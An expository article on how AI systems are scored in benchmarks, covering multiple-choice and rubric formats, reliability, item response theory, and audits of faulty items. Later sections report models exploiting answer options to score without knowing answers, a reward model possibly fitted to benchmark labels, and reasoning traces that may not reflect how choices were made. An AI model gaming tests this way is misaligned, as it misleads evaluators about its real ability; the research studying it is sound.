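# Multiple-choice and rubric-scored open-ended questions in AI evaluation: objectivity, rater effects and the stability of scores

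## Question formats, scores and what makes scoring objective

AI developers and outside testers find out what a system can do largely by asking it questions and scoring the answers. A fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring them is called a benchmark. Most systems tested this way are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some benchmarks list the possible answers and are scored with a key that marks the right one. Others ask for free text, which a person or a second model has to grade. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and the score is the same whoever applies the key, but listing the options changes the task, since recognising an answer is easier than coming up with it. Free text is closer to what people want from these systems, but the grader's habits affect the score.

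Schools and licensing bodies had to choose between question formats long before anyone tested a computer, and most of the vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits. An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *rater* is a person or model that assigns scores by judgment. ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE, lists readers, markers and judges as other names for raters, which is why AI papers often call a language model in this role an "LLM judge". A plainer name is *automated grader*.

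### One question in four forms

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) illustrates its critique of multiple-choice testing with a school science question: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity, and the correct answer is energy.

In the multiple-choice format, the system receives the question, four lettered options and a cue to answer, and it may answer with a single letter. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who introduced the widely used MMLU benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tested GPT-3 without having it write anything. They gave the model up to five solved examples and then the new question, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". The model assigned a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the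 next piece of text, and the researchers took the most probable letter as its choice. An answer scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average.

Without the options, the item becomes a short-answer question. The system receives only the question and produces a word or phrase, which the tester compares with a reference answer, "energy". A simple program can compare the two strings letter by letter, but it would mark "They are all kinds of energy" wrong. A person or a model can instead judge whether the answer means the same as the reference, which is called answer matching. Both methods still give a score of 1 or 0.

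For a longer answer, the tester might ask the system to explain in a paragraph what heat, light and sound have in common and how they differ. A rater then goes through a list of yes-or-no criteria:

- The answer names energy as the common term.
- It describes light as electromagnetic.
- It describes sound as a vibration travelling through a material.
- It connects heat with a difference in temperature.
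- It contains no false statement about physics.

Each criterion is worth one point, so the total ranges from 0 to 5. Some criteria are much harder to judge than others. Anyone can check whether the word "energy" appears in the right place, but the last criterion requires some knowledge of physics and a decision about how strict to be. Many textbooks reserve "heat" for energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one, so one rater might pass a sentence about the heat stored in a stove while another fails it.

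The tester could also keep the same instruction and paragraph but have the rater give the whole answer a single mark from 0 to 5. The rater would follow a short description of each level, perhaps "correct, complete and clear" for a 5 and "names energy but explains little" for a 2. Both the list of criteria and these level descriptions are *rubrics*, written guidance that a rater uses to score an open-ended answer. Testing specialists call the point-by-point method analytic scoring and the single overall mark holistic scoring. Under analytic scoring, a 3 means that the answer met three criteria, and anyone who doubts the score can ask which ones. A holistic 3 is an overall impression, and two raters who both give it may have had different faults in mind.

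ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* includes the scoring rules of an open-ended question in its definition of an item. By that definition, the checklist version and the single-mark version are different items even though the system receives the same words in both, and an evaluator who rewrites a rubric halfway through a project changes the test.

### Response format and scoring rule

These four forms differ in response format and scoring rule, which people often confuse. The response format is whether the respondent selects an answer or produces one. *Dichotomous* scoring has two values, right (1) and wrong (0), while *polytomous* scoring has three or more ordered values, such as 0 to 5. Both response formats are used with both kinds of scoring.

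| | Dichotomous (0 or 1) | Polytomous (three or more ordered values) |
|---|---|---|
| Select | One letter out of four; or two correct options out of five, with credit only for marking exactly those two | Two correct options out of five, with a point for each one marked |
| Produce | A one-word answer compared with a reference; a number written into a grid | A paragraph scored on five criteria and added up, or given one mark from 0 to 5 |

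The less familiar entries come from Hohensinn and Kubinger (2009), *On Varying Item Difficulty by Changing the Response Format*. They describe both ways of scoring items with several correct options. Their mathematics test for Austrian eighth-graders also included questions with no options, where pupils worked out a number and entered it in a grid. Scoring these answers was as mechanical as scoring multiple choice. Much AI testing in mathematics works the same way, in that the model writes a long free solution but the scorer checks only the final number.

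Dichotomous scoring is not necessarily mechanical, though. Each criterion on the checklist is scored 0 or 1, but a rater may assign every one of those scores by judgment. The number of possible values matters for the statistics because item response models, which relate the chance of each score to ability and difficulty, take one form for two values and another for several. But who can influence the score depends on how the 0 or 1 is assigned.

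### The narrow sense of "objective"

In the ETS glossary, scoring is objective when a response gets "the same score, no matter who does the scoring", because applying the rule takes no judgment. This definition covers only the step from response to score. Multiple choice with a key satisfies it, as does letter-by-letter comparison of short answers, even when the comparison marks a good answer wrong, since it marks that answer wrong for everybody. A single mark from 0 to 5 does not satisfy the definition, while a checklist comes closer the more its criteria resemble a search for a word.

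Using a machine does not by itself make scoring objective. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines automated scoring as computer scoring by "a rules-based approach". A language model that scores a paragraph against a rubric does not fit that definition well. Another model may score the same paragraph differently, so for the purposes of measurement a language model counts as a rater.

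Objective scoring still depends on human judgments, but people make them earlier, when they write the item. For the energy item, they decided that the common nature of heat, light and sound was worth asking about, and they wrote the key. They also chose the wrong options, or distractors, which according to ETS often represent common mistakes. Replacing "fuel" with "waves" would make the item harder without changing the key or the scoring rule, because light and sound both travel as waves and a half-informed respondent would find that option attractive.

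Keys can also be disputable or wrong. Balepur and colleagues reproduce an item in which Ash retakes a failed test and does well, and the answerer must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The key is "accomplished", but people who rated the options for Palta and colleagues (2024) found a different one most plausible. In that study, a supposedly wrong option got the highest plausibility rating for more than a fifth of the commonsense items. Balepur and colleagues also collect other faults from published benchmarks, including mislabelled answers, questions with two correct options and questions that lack the passage they refer to. Objective scoring does not protect against these faults, because every scorer who applies a faulty key makes the same mistake and their perfect agreement hides it.

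### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, writes an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

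Suppose thirty models take a test and their scores have a variance of 50, of which 40 comes from real differences in ability. The reliability is then 40/50, or 0.8. Testers can't observe the true scores (T) directly, so they estimate reliability from repeated measurement, for instance from the correlation between scores on two versions of a test.

*A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth identified three sources of error in examination marks: chance, personal differences among graders, and the error of taking a candidate's particular answers as representative of what the candidate can do. Objective scoring removes the differences among graders but leaves the other two. A different set of questions would still give a somewhat different score, and a second run of the same questions might too, because language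 models usually draw each next word at random from a probability distribution. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tester can make the output deterministic by always taking the most probable word. The score would still depend on which questions were chosen.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. A tester could score the paragraph on heat, light and sound by counting its letters. The scoring would be objective, and the scores might well separate wordy models from terse ones very consistently, but they would measure almost nothing about physics knowledge. Real cases are harder to spot. In one example from Balepur and colleagues, the respondent chooses "fuel" and justifies the choice by explaining, correctly, that heat, light and sound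 are all forms of energy. That response scores 0 under the answer key. Whether 0 is the right score depends on what the test is for. A tester interested in knowledge of physics would want to see the explanation, while one who needs a system that fills in forms correctly might not care.

### From teachers' marks to model benchmarks

*Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity* argues that testing is tied to objectivity more by history and rhetoric than by necessity, and much of that history concerns teachers who disagreed about marks. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English examination papers to 200 American high schools and got 142 usable replies. The marks for a single paper spread over as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100, and Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, notes that 22 of the teachers failed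 a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. The range overstates the usual disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme markers; by the figures in Brookhart and colleagues, about half the marks lay within 4 or 5 points of the middle. Marks for a geometry paper, which might be expected to vary less, varied more, with a corresponding figure of 7.5 points. Starch and Elliott thought this was partly because some teachers took off marks for untidy work and others ignored it, as Meadows and Billington report in their review of marking research. In a 1930 study, however, 25 English and 25 algebra teachers each marked 25 papers, and the typical teacher's marks correlated above 0.9 with the average mark. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because marking every paper ten points low does not change a teacher's correlation with the average. Marks still varied widely when Brimi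 had 73 teachers from one district mark the same essay out of 100. All had taken a course on the same seven traits of writing, yet their marks ran from 50 to 96. However, they had drawn up their own point schemes, and the essay argued against abortion, which may have widened the spread.

Frederick Kelly, who wrote a dissertation on the variability of teachers' marks, proposed to take the teacher's judgment out of marking. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, date his Kansas Silent Reading Test to 1915 (others say 1914) and count its items among the first multiple-choice questions ever published. One item, reprinted in Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, asks the child to draw a line around the animal that is useful on a farm: cow, tiger, rat or wolf. The instructions add that "No other answer is right", and a child who drew the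 line under "cow" instead of around it got no credit. Critics objected at once that such a test rewarded memory and missed reasoning. During the First World War, the US Army examined some 1.7 million recruits in a programme whose main written test was mostly multiple choice, and scoring machines later made the format cheap enough for almost any examination. Language-model researchers first borrowed questions from human exams and then built whole benchmarks in the same format. For MMLU, students gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice material for the GRE and the US medical licensing examination. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because it is simple to score, whereas free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Balepur and colleagues (2025) found that multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, Stanford's broad evaluation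 suite, 71% in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They estimated that only about 7% of the requests people send to ChatGPT ask it to assess or compare existing answers.

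## Why right-or-wrong scores give stable estimates

People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the system would do on questions that the benchmark doesn't contain. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a system that answers a share p of n questions correctly has a standard error of

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p) / n).

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 11 AI benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. The standard error is largest for a score of 50%, at 3.6 points. Reducing it to one point for a score of 80% would take 1,600 questions.

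When answers are scored right or wrong, the average determines the spread, so the tester can calculate the standard error from just the proportion correct (p) and the number of questions (n). With marks from 0 to 5, the same average can come with different spreads. A system that averages 4 may have earned a 4 on every question, or a 5 on four-fifths of the questions and a 0 on the rest. The first pattern has no spread, while the second, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has the same spread as right-or-wrong scores with the same mean. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) gives the general rule that no score between 0 and 1 can vary more than a right-or-wrong score with the same mean.

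So graded scores have no more sampling error than right-or-wrong scores, and often have less. Their weakness is rater severity, which doesn't affect scoring with an answer key. A rater who marks half a point too low on a scale from 0 to 5 lowers the average by 10 percentage points, and a longer test won't help, because the same rater is too strict on every question.

### From accuracy to ability

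Accuracy mixes the quality of the system with the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory (IRT) separates them by giving each system an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

An equivalent form of the equation is ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is why the unit of the scale is the logit. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% when ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two logits above. Because the chance depends only on θ − b, the scale has no natural zero, so testers set one by convention, for instance by making the average ability 0.

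The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong systems from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

A system whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the item's discrimination is a = 2, but only a 62% chance if a = 0.5.

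Neither model allows for guessing. A very weak system should get almost nothing right under both, whereas blind guessing on four options earns 25%. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

With c = 0.25, a system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The floor can differ from the guessing rate, because an attractive wrong option can make weak systems score below that rate.

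How much does one answer tell the tester about θ? Item information measures this as the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the answer:

I(θ) = (slope of P at θ)² / (P(1 − P)).

In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so an item's information simplifies to a²P(1 − P). It is largest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly, and it shrinks as the outcome becomes predictable. The total information is the sum across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 / √(total information).

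If a test has 100 items with discrimination 1 and difficulty equal to the system's ability, each item contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. The total is 25, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√25 = 0.20 logits. The accuracy formula gives the same result. At 50% right on 100 items, the standard error of the accuracy is 5 percentage points. Around that level, one logit of ability corresponds to 25 points of accuracy, so 5 points correspond to 0.20 logits.

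Near the top of the scale, the two errors move in opposite directions. If the same 100 items are so easy that the system gets 98% right, the standard error of its accuracy falls to 1.4 points, while the standard error of its ability rises to 0.71 logits. The tester can then be confident that the system would score about 98% on similar questions but still know little about how good it is. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of saturation was widespread. The hardest items in their benchmarks rarely exceeded a difficulty of 1, while the best systems had abilities well above 3.

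### What a guessing floor costs

A floor lowers the information because some right answers are lucky guesses. For the item in the example, with a = 1 and the difficulty equal to the ability, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance of the answer hardly changes, from 0.25 to 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The information falls from 0.25 to 0.1875² / 0.234 = 0.15. A hundred such items give a standard error of 0.26 logits, and getting back to 0.20 takes about 167 items (25 / 0.15).

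The loss is much larger when the items are hard for the system. If the system's ability is two logits above an item's difficulty, the item keeps 73% of the information it would have without the guessing floor. If it is two logits below, the item keeps only 26%, because most of the system's right answers are guesses. Making a multiple-choice test harder to leave room for future systems therefore makes its estimates of present systems considerably less precise.

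Guessing rarely succeeds on short-answer questions that a tester marks right or wrong against a reference, so in this calculation 100 of them give as precise an estimate as 167 four-option questions. This holds only if the marking is accurate and both versions test the same thing. They may not, because answer options can offer shortcuts as well as chances to guess.

### How many numbers the tester has to estimate

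With right-or-wrong scores, 100 items under the Rasch model need 100 difficulties. Scores with more than two values need more. Geoff Masters's partial-credit model treats a score from 0 to 4 as a staircase and gives each step its own threshold δ:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δₖ.

An item scored in five categories has four steps, so 100 such items have 400 thresholds. Fumiko Samejima's graded-response model instead describes the chance of scoring k or higher. It uses the two-parameter curve, with one discrimination per item and a separate threshold for each k.

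| Statistical model | Numbers per item | Numbers for 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 difficulty | 100 |
| Two-parameter | difficulty, discrimination | 200 |
| Three-parameter | difficulty, discrimination, floor | 300 |
| Partial credit, five categories | 4 thresholds | 400 |
| Graded response, five categories | 4 thresholds, discrimination | 500 |

If raters assign the scores, their severity needs estimating too, and the many-facet Rasch model adds at least one number per rater for it.

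The responses also spread unevenly over the thresholds. In the partial-credit model, the threshold between 0 and 1 depends mainly on the respondents who scored 0 or 1. Suppose 40 systems answer one item, and two score 0, three score 1 and the rest score higher. If those five systems have about the same ability, the logarithm of the ratio of 1s to 0s, ln(3/2), has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.91 logits. If the rater changes one mark from 0 to 1, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 and the threshold moves by almost a full logit. If no system scores exactly 1, the threshold has no finite estimate.

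By the same rough calculation, a right-or-wrong item that 20 of the 40 systems pass has a standard error of about 0.32. Estimates for items that nearly every system passes are also unstable, but each item has only one threshold to estimate. With 2,000 people in the same proportions, 100 would score 0 and 150 would score 1, and the standard error of the threshold between those scores would drop to 0.13.

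Questionnaire researchers often merge response categories that are rarely chosen. In *Employability and career beliefs inventory*, a study of a questionnaire for unemployed people, the researchers merged every category with 20 or fewer responses (20 was 1% of their participants). Under that rule, an item needs at least 105 respondents to keep five categories, and more if the responses are spread unevenly.

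Simulations for ordered scores suggest that even larger samples are needed. Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*, studied a graded-response model with several abilities and found that 500 respondents were enough in most cases, but that a 240-item test needed 1,000. Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, studied the single-ability version. For ten items with five categories, the typical error of the discriminations fell from 0.243 with 500 respondents to 0.143 with 1,500, and Ikeda recommends at least 1,000 when precise discriminations are needed. The number of respondents mattered much less for the ability estimates. They correlated above 0.98 with the true values in every condition, and their accuracy depended mostly on the number of items.

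### Tens of related systems instead of thousands of people

Few AI evaluations have 1,000 respondents. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how IRT performs with few systems, many items, and abilities that cluster instead of following a bell curve. They took item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, then simulated answers under three IRT models and tried four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates of item properties when there were few systems or their abilities were far from bell-shaped.

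One of the four was the type of neural network that Zhou and colleagues had used to fit four parameters per item to the answers of only 12 systems, which leaves three answers per parameter. They checked that the parameters stayed similar when they refitted the network to random subsets of the items, but that check doesn't address the small number of systems. Their broad finding of saturation is plausible, since the best systems got most of the questions right, but I would not rely much on the parameters of any single item.

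The effective sample size is also smaller than the number of systems. Many language models are variants of one another, or were trained on much the same text, and tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose 60 systems come from ten families of six, and the answers within a family correlate at 0.5. The standard survey formula for clustered samples gives 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 17 independent respondents. Asking the same system again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a respondent.

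Takayama and Shimizu used simulated systems with known abilities to measure how errors in the estimated item parameters depend on the number of systems tested. They drew abilities from a bell curve, gave 100 items random difficulties and discriminations, and had between 25 and 1,000 systems answer each item five times. The item parameter errors fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of systems, so halving the error takes four times as many systems. Errors in the estimated abilities fell in the same way as the number of items grew. These are best-case results, because the simulated systems were unrelated and their answers followed the two-parameter model.

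### What option probabilities add

On a multiple-choice question, a tester can also record the probability an AI system assigns to the correct option, which people taking an exam can't supply. Hendrycks and colleagues instead took GPT-3's most probable option as its choice. Two systems that assign 95% and 40% to the correct option may both get the item right, but the probabilities show the difference between them.

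Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response IRT fits right-or-wrong answers and probabilities with the same two-parameter curve. It uses the usual fitting criterion, x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), where x is 0 or 1 for a right-or-wrong answer and the recorded probability otherwise. This works if both kinds of record have the same expected value for a given ability and item.

In the researchers' simulations, adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 systems with right-or-wrong scores gave slightly smaller item errors than adding 100 more systems with right-or-wrong scores. When they instead started with 100 systems with probabilities and added right-or-wrong scores, the item errors rose at first, because the method gives a noisy record the same weight as a precise one. The size of the benefit depends on how little the simulated probabilities varied, which the researchers chose using earlier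 measurements as a guide.

They then fitted real MMLU results for 6,544 systems. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had probabilities, and 79 came from HELM, which had right-or-wrong scores; 22 systems appeared in both. For those 22, with the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of ability was 0.126 from the probabilities and 0.502 from the right-or-wrong scores, measured in standard deviations of ability among the leaderboard's systems. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, right-or-wrong scores would need about sixteen times as many questions to match the precision of the probabilities.

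However, the two kinds of record gave different estimates of ability, and the HELM scores tended to put the same system higher. Much of the difference arises because a system that gives the right option a probability of 60% gets full credit under right-or-wrong scoring but 0.6 when the probability is used as the score. When Takayama and Shimizu turned the leaderboard's probabilities into right-or-wrong scores by taking the most probable option, the average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. So the probabilities give a more precise measurement of something slightly different. They are also unavailable for many current systems, because the developer doesn't release them or the system reasons at length before it answers.

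### The case for graded scores

Option probabilities are a kind of graded score, and their precision is a reason to keep gradations. Under Samejima's model, if a rater scores answers from 0 to 4, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 logits and a discrimination of 1, the item gives 0.32 units of information for a system at ability 0. This is modestly more than the 0.25 from a right-or-wrong item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0. For a system at ability 2, the graded item still gives 0.25, while the right-or-wrong item gives only 0.105. Graded scores are most useful when the items don't match the system's level, since a strong system that passes everything can still earn a 3 on one answer and a 4 on another.

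The calculation assumes that the rater applies the scale without error and that the thresholds are known. It also gives little information about the effect of adding ever more categories. Ikeda found that going from four categories to seven barely improved the estimates, but the study had no two-category condition, so it can't show how much the first few extra categories help. A scale can also have very many values without needing very many thresholds. *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses* describes an item with three numbers (discrimination, difficulty and precision), and its simulations recovered all three well from 250 respondents.

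Even in multiple choice, a score of 0 or 1 leaves out information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled how 189 language models distributed their preferences over all the options of 31,554 items, including the wrong ones. Their statistical model predicted unseen results better than right-or-wrong IRT did. Most evaluations include far fewer language models.

Simpler statistical models tend to work better when there are few systems to evaluate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, treated yes-or-no rubric criteria as items and compared one-parameter and two-parameter models on six datasets, most with only 6 or 15 systems. On five of the six, the one-parameter model did better on both of two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. On the sixth, it did better on only one. Chen and colleagues argue that ordered scores can be more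 efficient where quality comes in degrees, but their trials of the graded-response model had mixed results.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a related test, in which the researchers chose the most informative MMLU items and used them to estimate accuracy on the full benchmark. For systems not used in the fitting, items chosen with the two-parameter model overstated accuracy by 10 percentage points, and those chosen with the three-parameter model overstated it by 18. Items chosen with the one-parameter model understated accuracy by 6.5 points in the original fit, and they did about as well on new systems as on old ones. A model with more parameters may fit the data better but give less accurate estimates for new systems.

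Right-or-wrong scoring gives more stable estimates than graded scoring when data are scarce. With thousands of respondents and careful raters, graded scores can give more information per item.

### What the models assume

Standard IRT assumes a single ability lies behind all the answers. Takayama and Shimizu checked this by looking for one dominant pattern in the correlations between items. In high school psychology, the strongest pattern accounted for 64% of the variation and was nearly 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large. These figures make a single ability score for abstract algebra hard to defend, at least for the systems in the study.

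Local independence is the assumption that, once ability is known, a right answer to one item doesn't change the chances of a right answer to another. Two questions about the same passage can easily violate it, which makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is. If the 100 items in the earlier example were really 50 pairs that every system either passed or failed together, the information would be 12.5 instead of 25, and the true standard error would be 0.28 logits instead of 0.20. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on what benchmark scores mean, that AI systems violate independence systematically, because they react to wording and format, and the questions in a benchmark often share their writers' style.

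IRT also requires each item to behave the same way for every system of a given ability. Ikeda repeats the traditional claim that item parameters don't depend on the sample of respondents, which is true only if the model fits. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that in AI evaluation, estimated abilities and difficulties do depend on which systems the tester included. A difficulty calibrated on last year's systems may not hold for systems that reason before they answer.

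All three assumptions also apply to graded scores, and a rater can add a violation of local independence by letting one overall impression influence several criteria.

### Ability and accuracy are different quantities

Jo and Wilson also object that IRT changes what is being measured without making this explicit. It replaces accuracy, the share of answers that were right, with ability, a parameter in a statistical model. Two systems with the same accuracy can have different abilities.

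Under the Rasch model, two systems that answer the same items and get the same number right have the same estimated ability. The two-parameter model instead weights each right answer by the item's discrimination (a), so a system that gets only an item with a = 2 right has a higher estimate than one that gets only an item with a = 0.5 right. In Jo and Wilson's experiment with seven language models, accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the systems alike. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on one of them because its questions were harder.

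The objection is right about what the numbers mean, and the choice between accuracy and IRT depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who needs the expected share of right answers on a fixed kind of question should report accuracy. IRT is more useful when systems have answered different questions, since a plain average then favors the system that got the easy ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that averages become unreliable in this situation and that the two-parameter model recovers the true order. Outside language tasks, though, its data were simulated from the two-parameter model itself, which favors that model.

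### How fitted models expose faulty items

A good item is one that better systems get right more often. Takayama and Shimizu found that 3,697 of 14,042 MMLU items had a fitted discrimination of zero. Not all of these are faulty. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had zero discrimination, but the subject was very hard for the older systems on the leaderboard. An item that strong systems get wrong more often than weak ones is much more suspicious.

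Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a detector on this idea. They collected the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, most of which ask the system to choose the better of two or more responses. They removed items on which nearly all comparisons were uninformative, such as those that every system answered alike, and estimated the abilities from items that followed the overall ranking. Then they fitted every remaining item with a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling, d, to the three-parameter one:

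P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong system agrees with the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 explained the answers better, which means that agreement with the key falls as ability rises. In one flagged item, about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better in the key claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

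The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that were not debatable were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 judged the items using arguments from several strong models, because people could not review 20,000 items by hand. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes accepted answer keys they considered debatable.

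The audit also flagged mislabelled items less accurately when it used fewer systems. With all 114 systems, 98% of the top 100 flagged items were mislabelled. The figure was still 97% with 57 systems, but fell to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. With seven systems, counting how many disagreed with the key worked slightly better than the four-parameter model.

A flag is a reason to check an item, but the item's key may still be correct. If weak systems guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option, the answers look the same as they would under a wrong key. Answers to flagged items can also suggest a problem with a system. One reward model, a type of model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the suspect keys on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its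 developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

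## What answer options add to a multiple-choice score

Even with a correct answer key, a multiple-choice item can give credit for an answer that the system could not have produced without seeing the options. Lucky guesses are the simplest case. A system that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score about 70%. Guessing makes the score less precise, but its average effect is easy to subtract. The other effects of listing the options are harder to correct for, because they depend on how the item writer chose the wrong options and how the system uses them.

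Partial knowledge helps more when a system can use it to eliminate options. On the item about heat, light and sound, a system that does not know the common term may still know that sound is neither a fuel nor a kind of matter. It can then guess between energy and electricity, with a half chance of being right. Some items also allow working backward. If the task is to solve 2x + 7 = 19 and the options are 4, 5, 6 and 8, the system can try each number in the equation until one fits. Options also show the expected form of the answer, such as its unit or level of detail.

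These effects are difficult to separate from real improvements in scoring. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, originally required free answers to match a reference exactly, so correct answers failed if they were worded differently. Its developers then listed the permitted answers for the affected questions and reran every model. This removed the wording penalty but raised the chance of guessing right on those questions from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. The developers could not tell how much of the change in scores came from removing the penalty and how much from the easier task of recognising an answer in a list.

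### What the options give away without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise they trained it on half of the test and evaluated it on the other half. The last column of the table rescales the results so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score.

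| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

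TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out among its four options gave high accuracy without the question, and a simple decision tree reached almost 80%. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option, so there is no longer an odd one out, but the trained model still got 83% on it. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and models that are merely prompted with its options do worse than on the original. After training, though, Qwen3-4B did better on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

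Such results show that the right and wrong options are separable: they differ in ways a model can learn from labelled examples. They don't show that every tested model uses those differences. An ordinary system hasn't had this training, and without it the same Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A system that also sees the question may know the answer. Chandak and colleagues accept this point, and treat their figures as a lower limit on how separable the options are, since a better classifier might score higher.

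Stronger models score well above chance from the answer options alone, without any special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models also saw the question.

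The researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC. A few strategies were superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others involved recalling facts, discarding options that were false statements, or working out what the missing question must have been. When a model guessed the question and got the item right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the item wrong. Reconstructing a question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high choices-only score doesn't prove an item is bad. But a model that had seen the benchmark in training would also find the question easier to reconstruct, and a reasoning trace may not describe how the model reached its choice.

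### How much the options help when the question is there

Choices-only accuracy does not measure how much a system gains from the options when it also has the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this gain with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They presented the questions in five ways: the options alone; the question with its options; the question alone; the question first, with the options shown only after the model had reasoned; and versions with "none of the above" in place of one option.

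Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with the options, A_MC, with accuracy in free text, A_FT, on questions with k options:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

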